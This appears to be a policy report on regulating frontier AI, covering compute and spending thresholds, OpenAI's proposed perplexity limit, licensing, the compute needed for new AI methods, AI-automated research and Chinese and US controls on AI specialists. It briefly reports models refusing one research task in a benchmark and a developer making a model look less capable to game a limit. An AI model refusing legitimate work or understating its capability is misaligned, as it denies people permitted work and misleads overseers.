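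Moving still takes time, because sites with enough electricity are scarce and a company that loses one may wait years for another grid connection. If dozens of towns refuse at once, the remaining sites become more expensive and some projects finish late. So local limits probably slow AI a little, though nobody has measured by how much. They also delay anyone who needs a new site, whether a frontier developer or a hospital group, and developers can keep upgrading the chips in their existing buildings.

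A national moratorium on building data centres would be harder to avoid, but companies could still build in Canada or the Gulf states. The US government could prevent much of that construction by refusing export licences for the chips. Each control would cover the other's main weakness, since the moratorium would apply only within the United States and the export rules don't restrict construction there. The current administration instead wants fast construction in the United States and tight limits on what Chinese companies can use abroad.

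## Rules for the companies that train the largest models

Export rules and limits on construction don't restrict what a developer trains on the chips it already has. To do that, a government has to regulate the developer. Companies employ the researchers and decide what the chips compute, so officials can supervise a few companies instead of following thousands of people or tracking millions of processors. Companies also keep records and can pay fines. The main weakness is that officials often know only what companies tell them.

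Legislators have several ways to define which companies must comply. The European Union's AI Act uses a training compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI, whatever they train. California and New York combine a compute threshold with a revenue test. In *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) reports that some members of the US Congress want to require developers to get a permit before they start training.

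| Rule | Who must obey | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models that took over 10²⁵ FLOP to train | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights, report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
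| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers that train a model with over 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety plan and follow it, describe new models, report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same large developers | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office for oversight | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
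| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | Companies above a level of annual spending on AI research or compute | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Ban Superintelligence Act (a bill) | Anyone who develops "advanced" AI, as a new department defines it | Get a permit, give officials full access to systems and data centres | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | 20 years in prison |

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual revenue, which is $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million. The Commission can also make a company withdraw a model from the European market. SB 53 gives California's attorney general no comparable power and mostly requires companies to disclose what they do.

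### Why training compute is a poor measure of danger

If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at the speed assumed earlier, a developer can reach the EU's threshold for about $5.6 million and California's for about $56 million. Training Grok 4 took fifty times as much computation as the EU's threshold. As chips get cheaper, a growing number of ordinary companies will pass that threshold, while better methods will let developers build dangerous models without reaching it.

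SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was a stricter predecessor of the state's current law. It initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Critics objected that this threshold would soon cover far more than the most advanced models, so the bill's sponsors also required the training compute to cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

In the same month, OpenAI released o1. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to reason at length before replying. It did far better than earlier models in mathematics and programming, and it improved further when users gave it more time to think. That extra computation is inference, which happens after training, so a training threshold doesn't count it. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that outperformed many frontier models at programming. Ball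 and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took Qwen2.5-32B, an existing model from Alibaba, and trained it further on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The result beat o1-mini on most of the tests DeepSeek published. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each of the model's weights and each token, or piece of a word, that it reads. Qwen2.5-32B has about 32.5 billion weights and read 18 trillion tokens:

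6 × 32.5 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's extra training added very little to this, so the total is about a third of the EU's threshold. The expensive computing went into R1, and R1's owner had already paid for it.

Developers and regulators can also disagree about which computing counts toward a threshold. When legislators first proposed thresholds, about 99% of training compute went into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, observers estimated that later stages used 10% to 20%. California counts those stages, but Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count a run that failed and had to restart, or the computing that produced artificial training data. Their hardest case is a large model that discovers a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a small model under the threshold. A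 company that wants to avoid the rules will prefer the answers that keep its total low, and regulators who suspect this will have to check its calculations.

### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of thresholds mostly accept all this. Supporters of SB 1047 called its compute threshold a rough proxy for the next generation of models. A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance from the model's size and the amount of data, but testing for dangerous abilities requires a finished model and experts who agree on what to test. In the defenders' view, the threshold only determines which developers must run those tests.

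The EU's version also allows for corrections. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold itself.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in general, since the law often uses them, but they expect this one to get steadily worse. They also concede that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any threshold legislators set today. If so, the threshold will cover the leading models, but it will also create much unnecessary paperwork for others and miss small models with one dangerous skill. Those flaws seem acceptable in a duty to report and test, but they would be more serious in a ban.

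*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives a reason to expect more of these misses. Once developers get most of their gains from sources other than larger pretraining runs, frontier development spreads more widely and regulators have more kinds of competitors to watch.

### Rules that follow the developer

Companies change more slowly than methods do. In 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American firms at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A rule triggered by that spending would still apply if the next breakthrough came from longer inference or a technique not yet invented. American regulators already oversee banks and insurers as companies, because financial products change too fast for a rule on each one.

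A rule that applies to the company can also cover conduct that isn't tied to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples are guarding secret algorithms and watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems.

Spending is a better test than revenue for deciding which companies to cover. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing to sell would escape California's heavier duties but meet a spending test, and it might be training the most dangerous model. Neither test would cover a small firm that distils a capable model cheaply, and a spending test might include a carmaker with a large research budget for self-driving. A legislature could reduce both errors by covering any company that meets either a spending test or a compute test, and by letting officials exempt companies like the carmaker.

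The American state laws may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would override them for three years. A Senate draft from September would do the same, but in exchange it would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

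Some developers say they want stricter rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough" (*Policy on the AI Exponential*, 2026). He then set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The evaluators would address the biggest weakness of company rules, which is that officials have to rely on the company's own account.

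### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different number to limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has never seen. For each token, the model gives a probability to the one that actually comes next. Researchers take the negative logarithm of each probability and average the results:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Better models score lower on both measures. The loss is also called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss when researchers measure it before the later stages of training.

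Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most surprising new abilities come from better prediction, and he published the company's own scores. He expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on a limit and not cross it until they have reached some concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

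Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and developers could relax these limits as safety methods improve. They call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they don't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to developers that broke the rules.

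Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on perplexity doesn't go out of date as more efficient pretraining methods let developers reach the same perplexity with less compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who prefers it to compute alone for this reason.

Setting the limits would require quick decisions. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's scores for 13 models on text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Reducing it from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the old rate, but would take about seven weeks at the new one.

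Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A cap on pretraining alone would therefore push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

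OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A perplexity limit that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

A developer could also game the limit by making its model look less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

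Comparing models from different companies is an easier problem. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 800. If one splits the page into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 0.62, and the second wrongly looks closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment is not hard.

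Under a cap, researchers could also keep finding better training methods that go unused. A company that later broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very fast. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, because even a temporary delay is useful and a weak standard can be strengthened later. They would like it much more with a limit on new pretraining methods, which would bring regulators back to controlling research.

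Both companies would be regulated by whatever measure they choose, so governments should be wary of letting them choose it themselves. Which measure is used may also matter less than who checks it. A legislature could combine compute, perplexity and spending, since a developer would find it harder to avoid all three thresholds than just one.

### Licences before training

Under a licensing law, a developer must persuade officials to allow a model before training it, whereas the EU and state rules let the developer train it unless officials find a reason to object.

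Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, makes the case that waiting for release is too late. If a data centre has poor security, a rival country could steal the model before anyone has tested it. Lawsuits come later still, after the harm. Smith describes how separate licences could work for OpenAI and Microsoft:

1. Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre.
2. OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there.
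3. OpenAI would need another to release the model.

Officials could attach conditions at each stage, such as protection against theft, regular tests during training and monitoring after release. The Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a new agency could run the system.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, goes further. A secretary of artificial intelligence would decide which systems count as advanced and could adjust the threshold over time. The bill provides for prison terms for the worst offenders and ten-year industry bans for individual employees, Wilkins reports. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but it's unclear whether the party's moderates will support the bill.

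Licensing is mostly enforceable for frontier models at present, because they are hard to train in secret. A run on tens of thousands of chips shows up in electricity use and in cloud companies' bills, and the people who work on it can disclose it. Critics who call licensing unenforceable are right that small runs can be hidden. A developer could also move abroad, so a national licence would work much better alongside export controls on chips.

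Officials deciding whether to grant a licence can't establish that the finished model will be safe. Before training there is no model to test, and Smith admits that the science of evaluating AI is in its infancy. Officials can check a company's security and plans, then stop the run if an early test looks bad. But if they require applicants to prove that the finished model will be safe, they will refuse nearly everyone, and the licence requirement will amount to a ban. Some of the bill's supporters would presumably welcome a ban, but they should defend the bill as one.

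Licensing could also protect large firms from competition, as Smith acknowledges, because a big company can hire lawyers for the application and a start-up often can't. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders opposed licences and audits for AI below superintelligence, so that innovation could continue, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. The usual reply is to exempt everyone below the frontier. A company that can spend a billion dollars on a training run can afford an application, so the exemption answers most of the objection for now. But the licensed firms can still shape the rules, because most of the experts work for them or at universities, and an agency that can't judge a training plan by itself will rely on the applicants.

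Objections to surveillance are the most likely to grow. Full access to a few companies' data centres would be similar to the access bank examiners already have, although the data centres may also hold many other customers' private data. But if better methods keep reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model, officials will have to either lower the threshold, and so inspect universities and ordinary businesses, or let dangerous training runs go ahead without a licence. American courts might also object if the licence conditions restrict what researchers may publish.

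## How much computing power a new AI idea needs

Better methods weaken every rule based on the amount of compute used, but researchers need compute to find those methods because they test an idea by training models with and without it. If a useful test takes thousands of chips, a government that controls chips also controls research and doesn't need to regulate researchers. But research that needs only eight chips per test will continue under almost any chip control a government could enforce.

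### Thirty-six ideas and what they cost

In July 2025 Peter Barnett, who later wrote *The Closing Window*, made the first attempt to measure how much computing power new AI ideas need, in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models with published weights whose developers had described the training in detail. The list includes some innovations that the developers had carried over from earlier versions. All 36 concern pretraining, and they range from the Transformer itself to ways of splitting text into tokens and spreading a training run over many chips.

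For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total compute researchers used to train models for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also recorded the combined speed of their chips. The Transformer's inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. A single H100, at the speed assumed earlier, could repeat all their experiments in about eleven hours.

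Nine of the 36 ideas took almost no computation, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Testing one method of dividing a training run among chips took the equivalent of about 480 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have developed under a compute cap. A cap on operations would limit how many each laboratory may run, for example to 10²¹ FLOP a month, while a cap on hardware would limit the chips it may own and use. He found that a cap at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap of eight H100 chips.

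Eight H100 chips fit in one server and can perform 10²¹ operations in about 35 hours. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable because he knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

Barnett concluded that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also thinks American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for algorithmic experiments. He suggests combining caps with legal restrictions. One draft treaty would ban some algorithmic research.

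### Why caps might bite harder than that

The full list of innovations gives some reason to doubt this conclusion. Of the 36, 18 stayed under 10²¹ FLOP, but these are mostly the older ones. All eight innovations from 2024 exceeded that threshold, and seven of them took more than sixty times that amount.

The two kinds of cap also exclude different ideas. Six of the 18 innovations that met the cap on total computation needed more hardware than eight H100s, so both caps together would have allowed only about a third of the list. The hardware result is based on only 23 innovations, because Barnett had no hardware figure for the other 13. Twelve of those 13 used more than 10²¹ FLOP, so many of their inventors probably had more than eight H100s' worth of chips.

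New ideas are also becoming more expensive to develop. Excluding innovations that took almost no computation, the number of operations used to develop an idea grew about 2.5-fold a year and the hardware used grew 2.1-fold, while the computing power a dollar buys grew only 1.3-fold. If these trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. Barnett accepts that caps at that level may slow research. Such caps would still be only a tenth to a hundredth of the computing power frontier developers used to train models in 2025.

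But researchers who have more chips run bigger experiments, whether or not they need to. Under a cap, they would stop unpromising tests early and look for ideas that work at small scale, so the estimates overstate how much compute an idea requires. They also leave out failed experiments, later tests on larger models and the earlier research each idea built on, all of which would raise the total. The estimates also don't cover the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI, or anything that happens after pretraining. Nobody knows whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

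### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Barnett counted every innovation equally, though a few may account for most of the progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which ones. They started from an earlier estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers took a small modern Transformer and removed its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer, gave less than a tenfold gain at this size.

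They then trained Transformers of several sizes alongside LSTMs, the networks that many language models used before 2017. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating this trend to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 10²² FLOP, gave a 352-fold advantage.

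A further gain of 3.7-fold came from the "Chinchilla" rule, which corrected how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. The remaining improvements contributed 2.6-fold:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

That is still about six or seven times short of 22,000, and better data may explain part of the gap.

If this is right, a compute cap would deny developers most of the benefit of better methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that in training runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better methods might have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the improvement in chips over the same time. A cap could also hide good ideas, because an innovation that looks modest in a small test may matter much more at large scale. Small tests also often make ideas look better than they are. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5,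 on the many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

Barnett's figures show, however, that a cap of 10²¹ FLOP would have prevented the Chinchilla discovery, which brought a 3.7-fold gain, and allowed the invention of the Transformer, which brought a 352-fold gain. Inventing the Transformer took a twenty-fifth of the cap, while the Chinchilla experiments took about a hundred times the cap. An earlier team had got the Chinchilla balance wrong partly because its models were too small. The cap would mainly have stopped anyone from using the Transformer at full size.

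The 352 figure is also uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so they had to extrapolate their results to about 100,000 times as much compute. They acknowledge that a small error in the slope could change the figure considerably.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

A laboratory that is short of chips could hire more researchers to choose its experiments more carefully. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well one input replaces another. If σ is above 1, researchers and chips are substitutes, and good researchers can largely make up for missing chips. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers mostly wait for chips.

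Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When researchers become expensive relative to compute, a company that can substitute one for the other will buy more compute per employee. This gives an equation they could fit to the data:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

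One study estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing power and researchers at 2.58, which means that either can readily replace the other. If researchers are assumed to need experiments close to the size of the best models, the estimate falls to about zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without more chips. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, while models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive.

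Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed, and they concede it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also depends heavily on method, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

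### How fast the compute requirement falls

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), is that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated a much faster fall for 2023 to 2025. For each level on a capability index, he measured how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach it fell. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. He expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Ho has since raised his best guess to 10-fold, with a range of 2 to 50.

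These researchers measured somewhat different things. Scher's rate describes catching up with a level that another company has already reached. Distillation, which trains a model on a larger model's outputs, makes catching up appear to need less compute than it does, because nobody counts the larger model's compute. Scher also included some gains from training after pretraining, which Ho's 2024 estimate leaves out. Some recent models may score well only because their developers trained them for the tests, which would make progress look faster than it was.

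Better data also matters. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compared old and new training recipes on old and new collections of text, and found that most of the improvement came from the text. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held the data and the model's size fixed and found progress of only about 1.6-fold a year.

The high estimates are also noisy. Scher's rates for individual capability levels ranged from 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold a year. Ho gives the extreme example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. As a yearly rate, that would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold. One reader objected that Scher's result depended on Grok 3 and a large Llama model. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44-fold a year, while the median stayed at 16-fold.

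To see how much the rate matters, suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP today. The time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough is:

years = ln(10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁴) ÷ ln(yearly reduction)

A thousand H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in under twelve days. The last column of the table shows when eight H100s could do the training in a month, at which point almost no inspection could detect it.

| Yearly reduction | Estimate | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until eight H100s can do it in a month |
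|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 9.8 | 18 |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| 10-fold | Ho's later guess for Epoch AI | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 20-fold | Scher's expectation | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 60-fold | Scher's weighted average | 1.1 | 2.1 |

A regulator should probably plan for the faster rates once any developer has built a model with the dangerous capability, because others can then copy its methods and train on its answers. Before that, nobody has a stronger model to learn from, so a slower rate seems more likely. Preventing the first such model may therefore gain more time than the 60-fold figure implies. All these rates come from a period when leading researchers had more chips every year. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a strict limit on chips would slow progress, though nobody has tested by how much.

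### When AI does the research

So far the researchers have been people, but that is changing. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. They wrote eight research tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and allowed each attempt up to 40 hours on one H100. The tested model only designed experiments and interpreted the results. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task.

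Jaffe and Sherburn gave each AI model a multiplier by comparing it with the best human attempt. A model that needs 20 hours of computing to match what that attempt achieved in 40 has a multiplier of 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

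Forty hours on an H100 is about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so six or seven such projects would fit under a cap of 10²¹ FLOP. AI already outperforms experts at the small-scale research that Barnett's caps would have allowed.

The tasks were easier than real research, partly because each came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the problems, and choosing well is a large part of a researcher's skill. They found no wholly new idea in the 540 final submissions they examined from the models, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

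There are signs of automation inside companies too. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex completed very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in spring 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

A government can interview a few thousand researchers or restrict their travel, but as Barnett argues, such measures would be far less effective if AI systems did the research. Scher adds that AI systems that do research are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, though monitoring the AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections.

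Chips would matter more, because they would supply the researchers as well as the experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the size of the AI workforce is:

AI researchers = algorithm quality × inference compute ÷ compute needed per copy

A laboratory of AI researchers that loses half its chips also loses half its staff, whereas human researchers can keep thinking without chips. Better algorithms weaken limits on chips, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. A large AI workforce might also learn to do without some experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made one model think much longer between experiments, its multiplier rose 1.38-fold, but the uncertainty range includes no gain. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI expects another limit, because even millions of AI researchers would have to divide up their work and combine the results.

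Access to strong models would become a separate target for rules. A developer that keeps its weights private can monitor customers' requests and refuse to help with some research. Models already refuse some work of this kind. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. The developer loses this control if it publishes the weights or a thief copies them. A few servers could then run both the AI researchers and their experiments, so a government would have to monitor every small cluster able to run the model.

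## China's exit controls on AI specialists and US limits on sharing knowledge with foreigners

To control research that needs only a few chips, a government has to target the researchers. China and the United States already restrict individual AI specialists. China decides whether some may travel abroad, and the United States limits what foreign employees of American companies may learn at work. Both governments mainly want to keep valuable knowledge away from rivals.

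### Permission to travel

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported that Chinese agencies had begun requiring leading AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad. The agencies choose people by their importance to the country rather than just by rank or employer. They have told some founders, researchers and executives that they need approval.

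China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and managers of state-owned firms. Some AI engineers at private companies already had to report their trips, though they didn't necessarily need permission. In 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, officials told top AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States.

The Chinese government tells people individually that they are restricted, and has published neither their names nor its criteria. Companies have asked top researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Researchers whose employers hold their passports can't easily leave, whatever the penalty for leaving without permission. It is not publicly known what that penalty is, or whether someone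 who is refused permission can appeal.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that some specialists' families now also needed approval to travel. According to InternetUA, spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies need permission even for short trips, and officials plan to add more people over time. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, notes that this is not a complete travel ban and may not apply to every restricted specialist's family. The rule is probably meant to bring specialists home, since those with family in China have a strong reason to return.

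Meta bought Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, for $2 billion. Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase and, according to the Financial Times, barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while it investigated. Bloomberg's sources said the wider travel restrictions were not necessarily a response to Manus. But the case shows why export controls on goods may seem inadequate to Beijing, because a company whose main asset is its employees' skill can move abroad without shipping anything.

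### The exit rules of September 2026

A new regulation, State Council Order No. 841, took effect on 15 September. Much of it concerns travel documents, foreign visitors and the agencies that arrange travel papers, but Article 4 also deals with technology. The translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) says that the commerce ministry and other central departments may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if the person meets two conditions:

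- The person has broken rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters.
- The violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

The regulation sets no time limit for such a ban, but it sets a range of six months to three years for people detained over fraudulent travel documents or illegal border crossings, and for people who broke the law abroad in ways that harmed national security. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, points out that embassies and provincial governments can judge what a person did abroad.

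Under Article 6, the department that imposes a ban must tell the person in writing why, on what legal basis, and how to seek redress. The department can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The government treats advanced AI as a security matter, so a researcher could find out about a ban only at the airport and never be told the reason.

Lawyers disagree about how far the new power goes. Song and Guan (2026), in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, say that a person's job or employer is not enough to justify an exit ban and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approvals. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese centre for export-control information, thinks the regulation also gives a clear basis for stopping people who have broken no export rule from leaving. The wording of Article 4 supports Song and Guan. The disagreement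 may matter little in practice, because a law in force since 2013 already lets central departments stop anyone whose departure may endanger national security or interests.

The travel approvals began months before the new regulation and apply to people, including children, whom nobody has accused of a violation, so the regulation doesn't explain them. The approvals probably rest on the older law or on informal pressure through employers.

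Article 4 could still affect many researchers, because they can export technology without meaning to. Song and Guan warn companies that a conversation, a laptop, cloud storage or remote access to a computer might count as a cross-border transfer. They advise companies to keep written records of what technical staff may discuss abroad, and to check the legal position before an employee joins a foreign competitor.

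Officials defend the regulation as a response to abuses. In an interview published by Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, officials from the justice and public security ministries and the immigration administration said that some people had left China in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology. They also said that criminals had tricked some citizens into going abroad. The regulation still alarmed many people. One Beijing resident, quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), said he had felt no panic until warnings about 15 September filled his social media. In a statement carried by Beijing News (2026), the justice ministry replied that anyone who expected ordinary travel to become harder had misread the rules.

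The officials' argument is reasonable for someone who has sold controlled technology and may do it again, but it doesn't justify making a law-abiding engineer or their spouse ask permission for a holiday. The industry ministry did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the travel approvals.

### China's proposed list of AI technologies

Whether a researcher has broken an export rule depends on which technologies the government controls. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, AI agents and computing clusters. They took public comments until 15 November.

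*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes how the proposal distinguishes transferring a technology from offering a service. Suppose a bank in Brazil wants to use a Chinese model on the list. According to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, the controls would not cover use through a website, an app or an API (a connection that lets the bank's software send requests to the developer's computers). If the developer instead installed the model on the bank's own servers, it would be transferring the technology and might need a licence.

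This distinction makes sense for a government that wants to export AI while keeping control of it, although foreign customers could still train their own models on a service's answers.

The proposal would grant automatic licences for open-source models, so a company could face more scrutiny for licensing a model privately to one foreign customer than for publishing it worldwide. The government may accept this because published models attract users abroad. The weights also don't reveal everything about how the company trained the model, so the engineers who know the rest remain valuable.

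The list and the exit rules could reinforce each other. If the ministries adopt the list, an engineer who explains a controlled training method to a foreign company without permission could break a technology export rule. The violation could then be grounds for an exit ban when the engineer next visits China.

### Exporting knowledge without leaving the United States

US law restricts sharing knowledge with foreigners through a rule on "deemed exports". Under the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but people on ordinary work visas do. The rule doesn't cover published information, so colleagues of any nationality may discuss a published paper.

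Chip-makers, aircraft manufacturers and universities have worked under this rule for decades. They usually know where their controlled information is, such as in design files, and can restrict access to it. An AI company has a harder problem, because its models can produce controlled information that nobody has stored.

Suppose a Chinese engineer at an AI company in San Francisco asks an unreleased model for help with a manufacturing problem, and the answer includes unpublished details of a process that the company would need a licence to send to China. The company may have exported the process to China, even though the engineer never left the office and nobody knew in advance what the answer would contain.

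Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues that this risk is greatest for employees who work with powerful internal models, which usually have fewer restrictions than the public versions. For example, a safety tester checking whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon has to try to get dangerous information out of it, and some of that information may be controlled.

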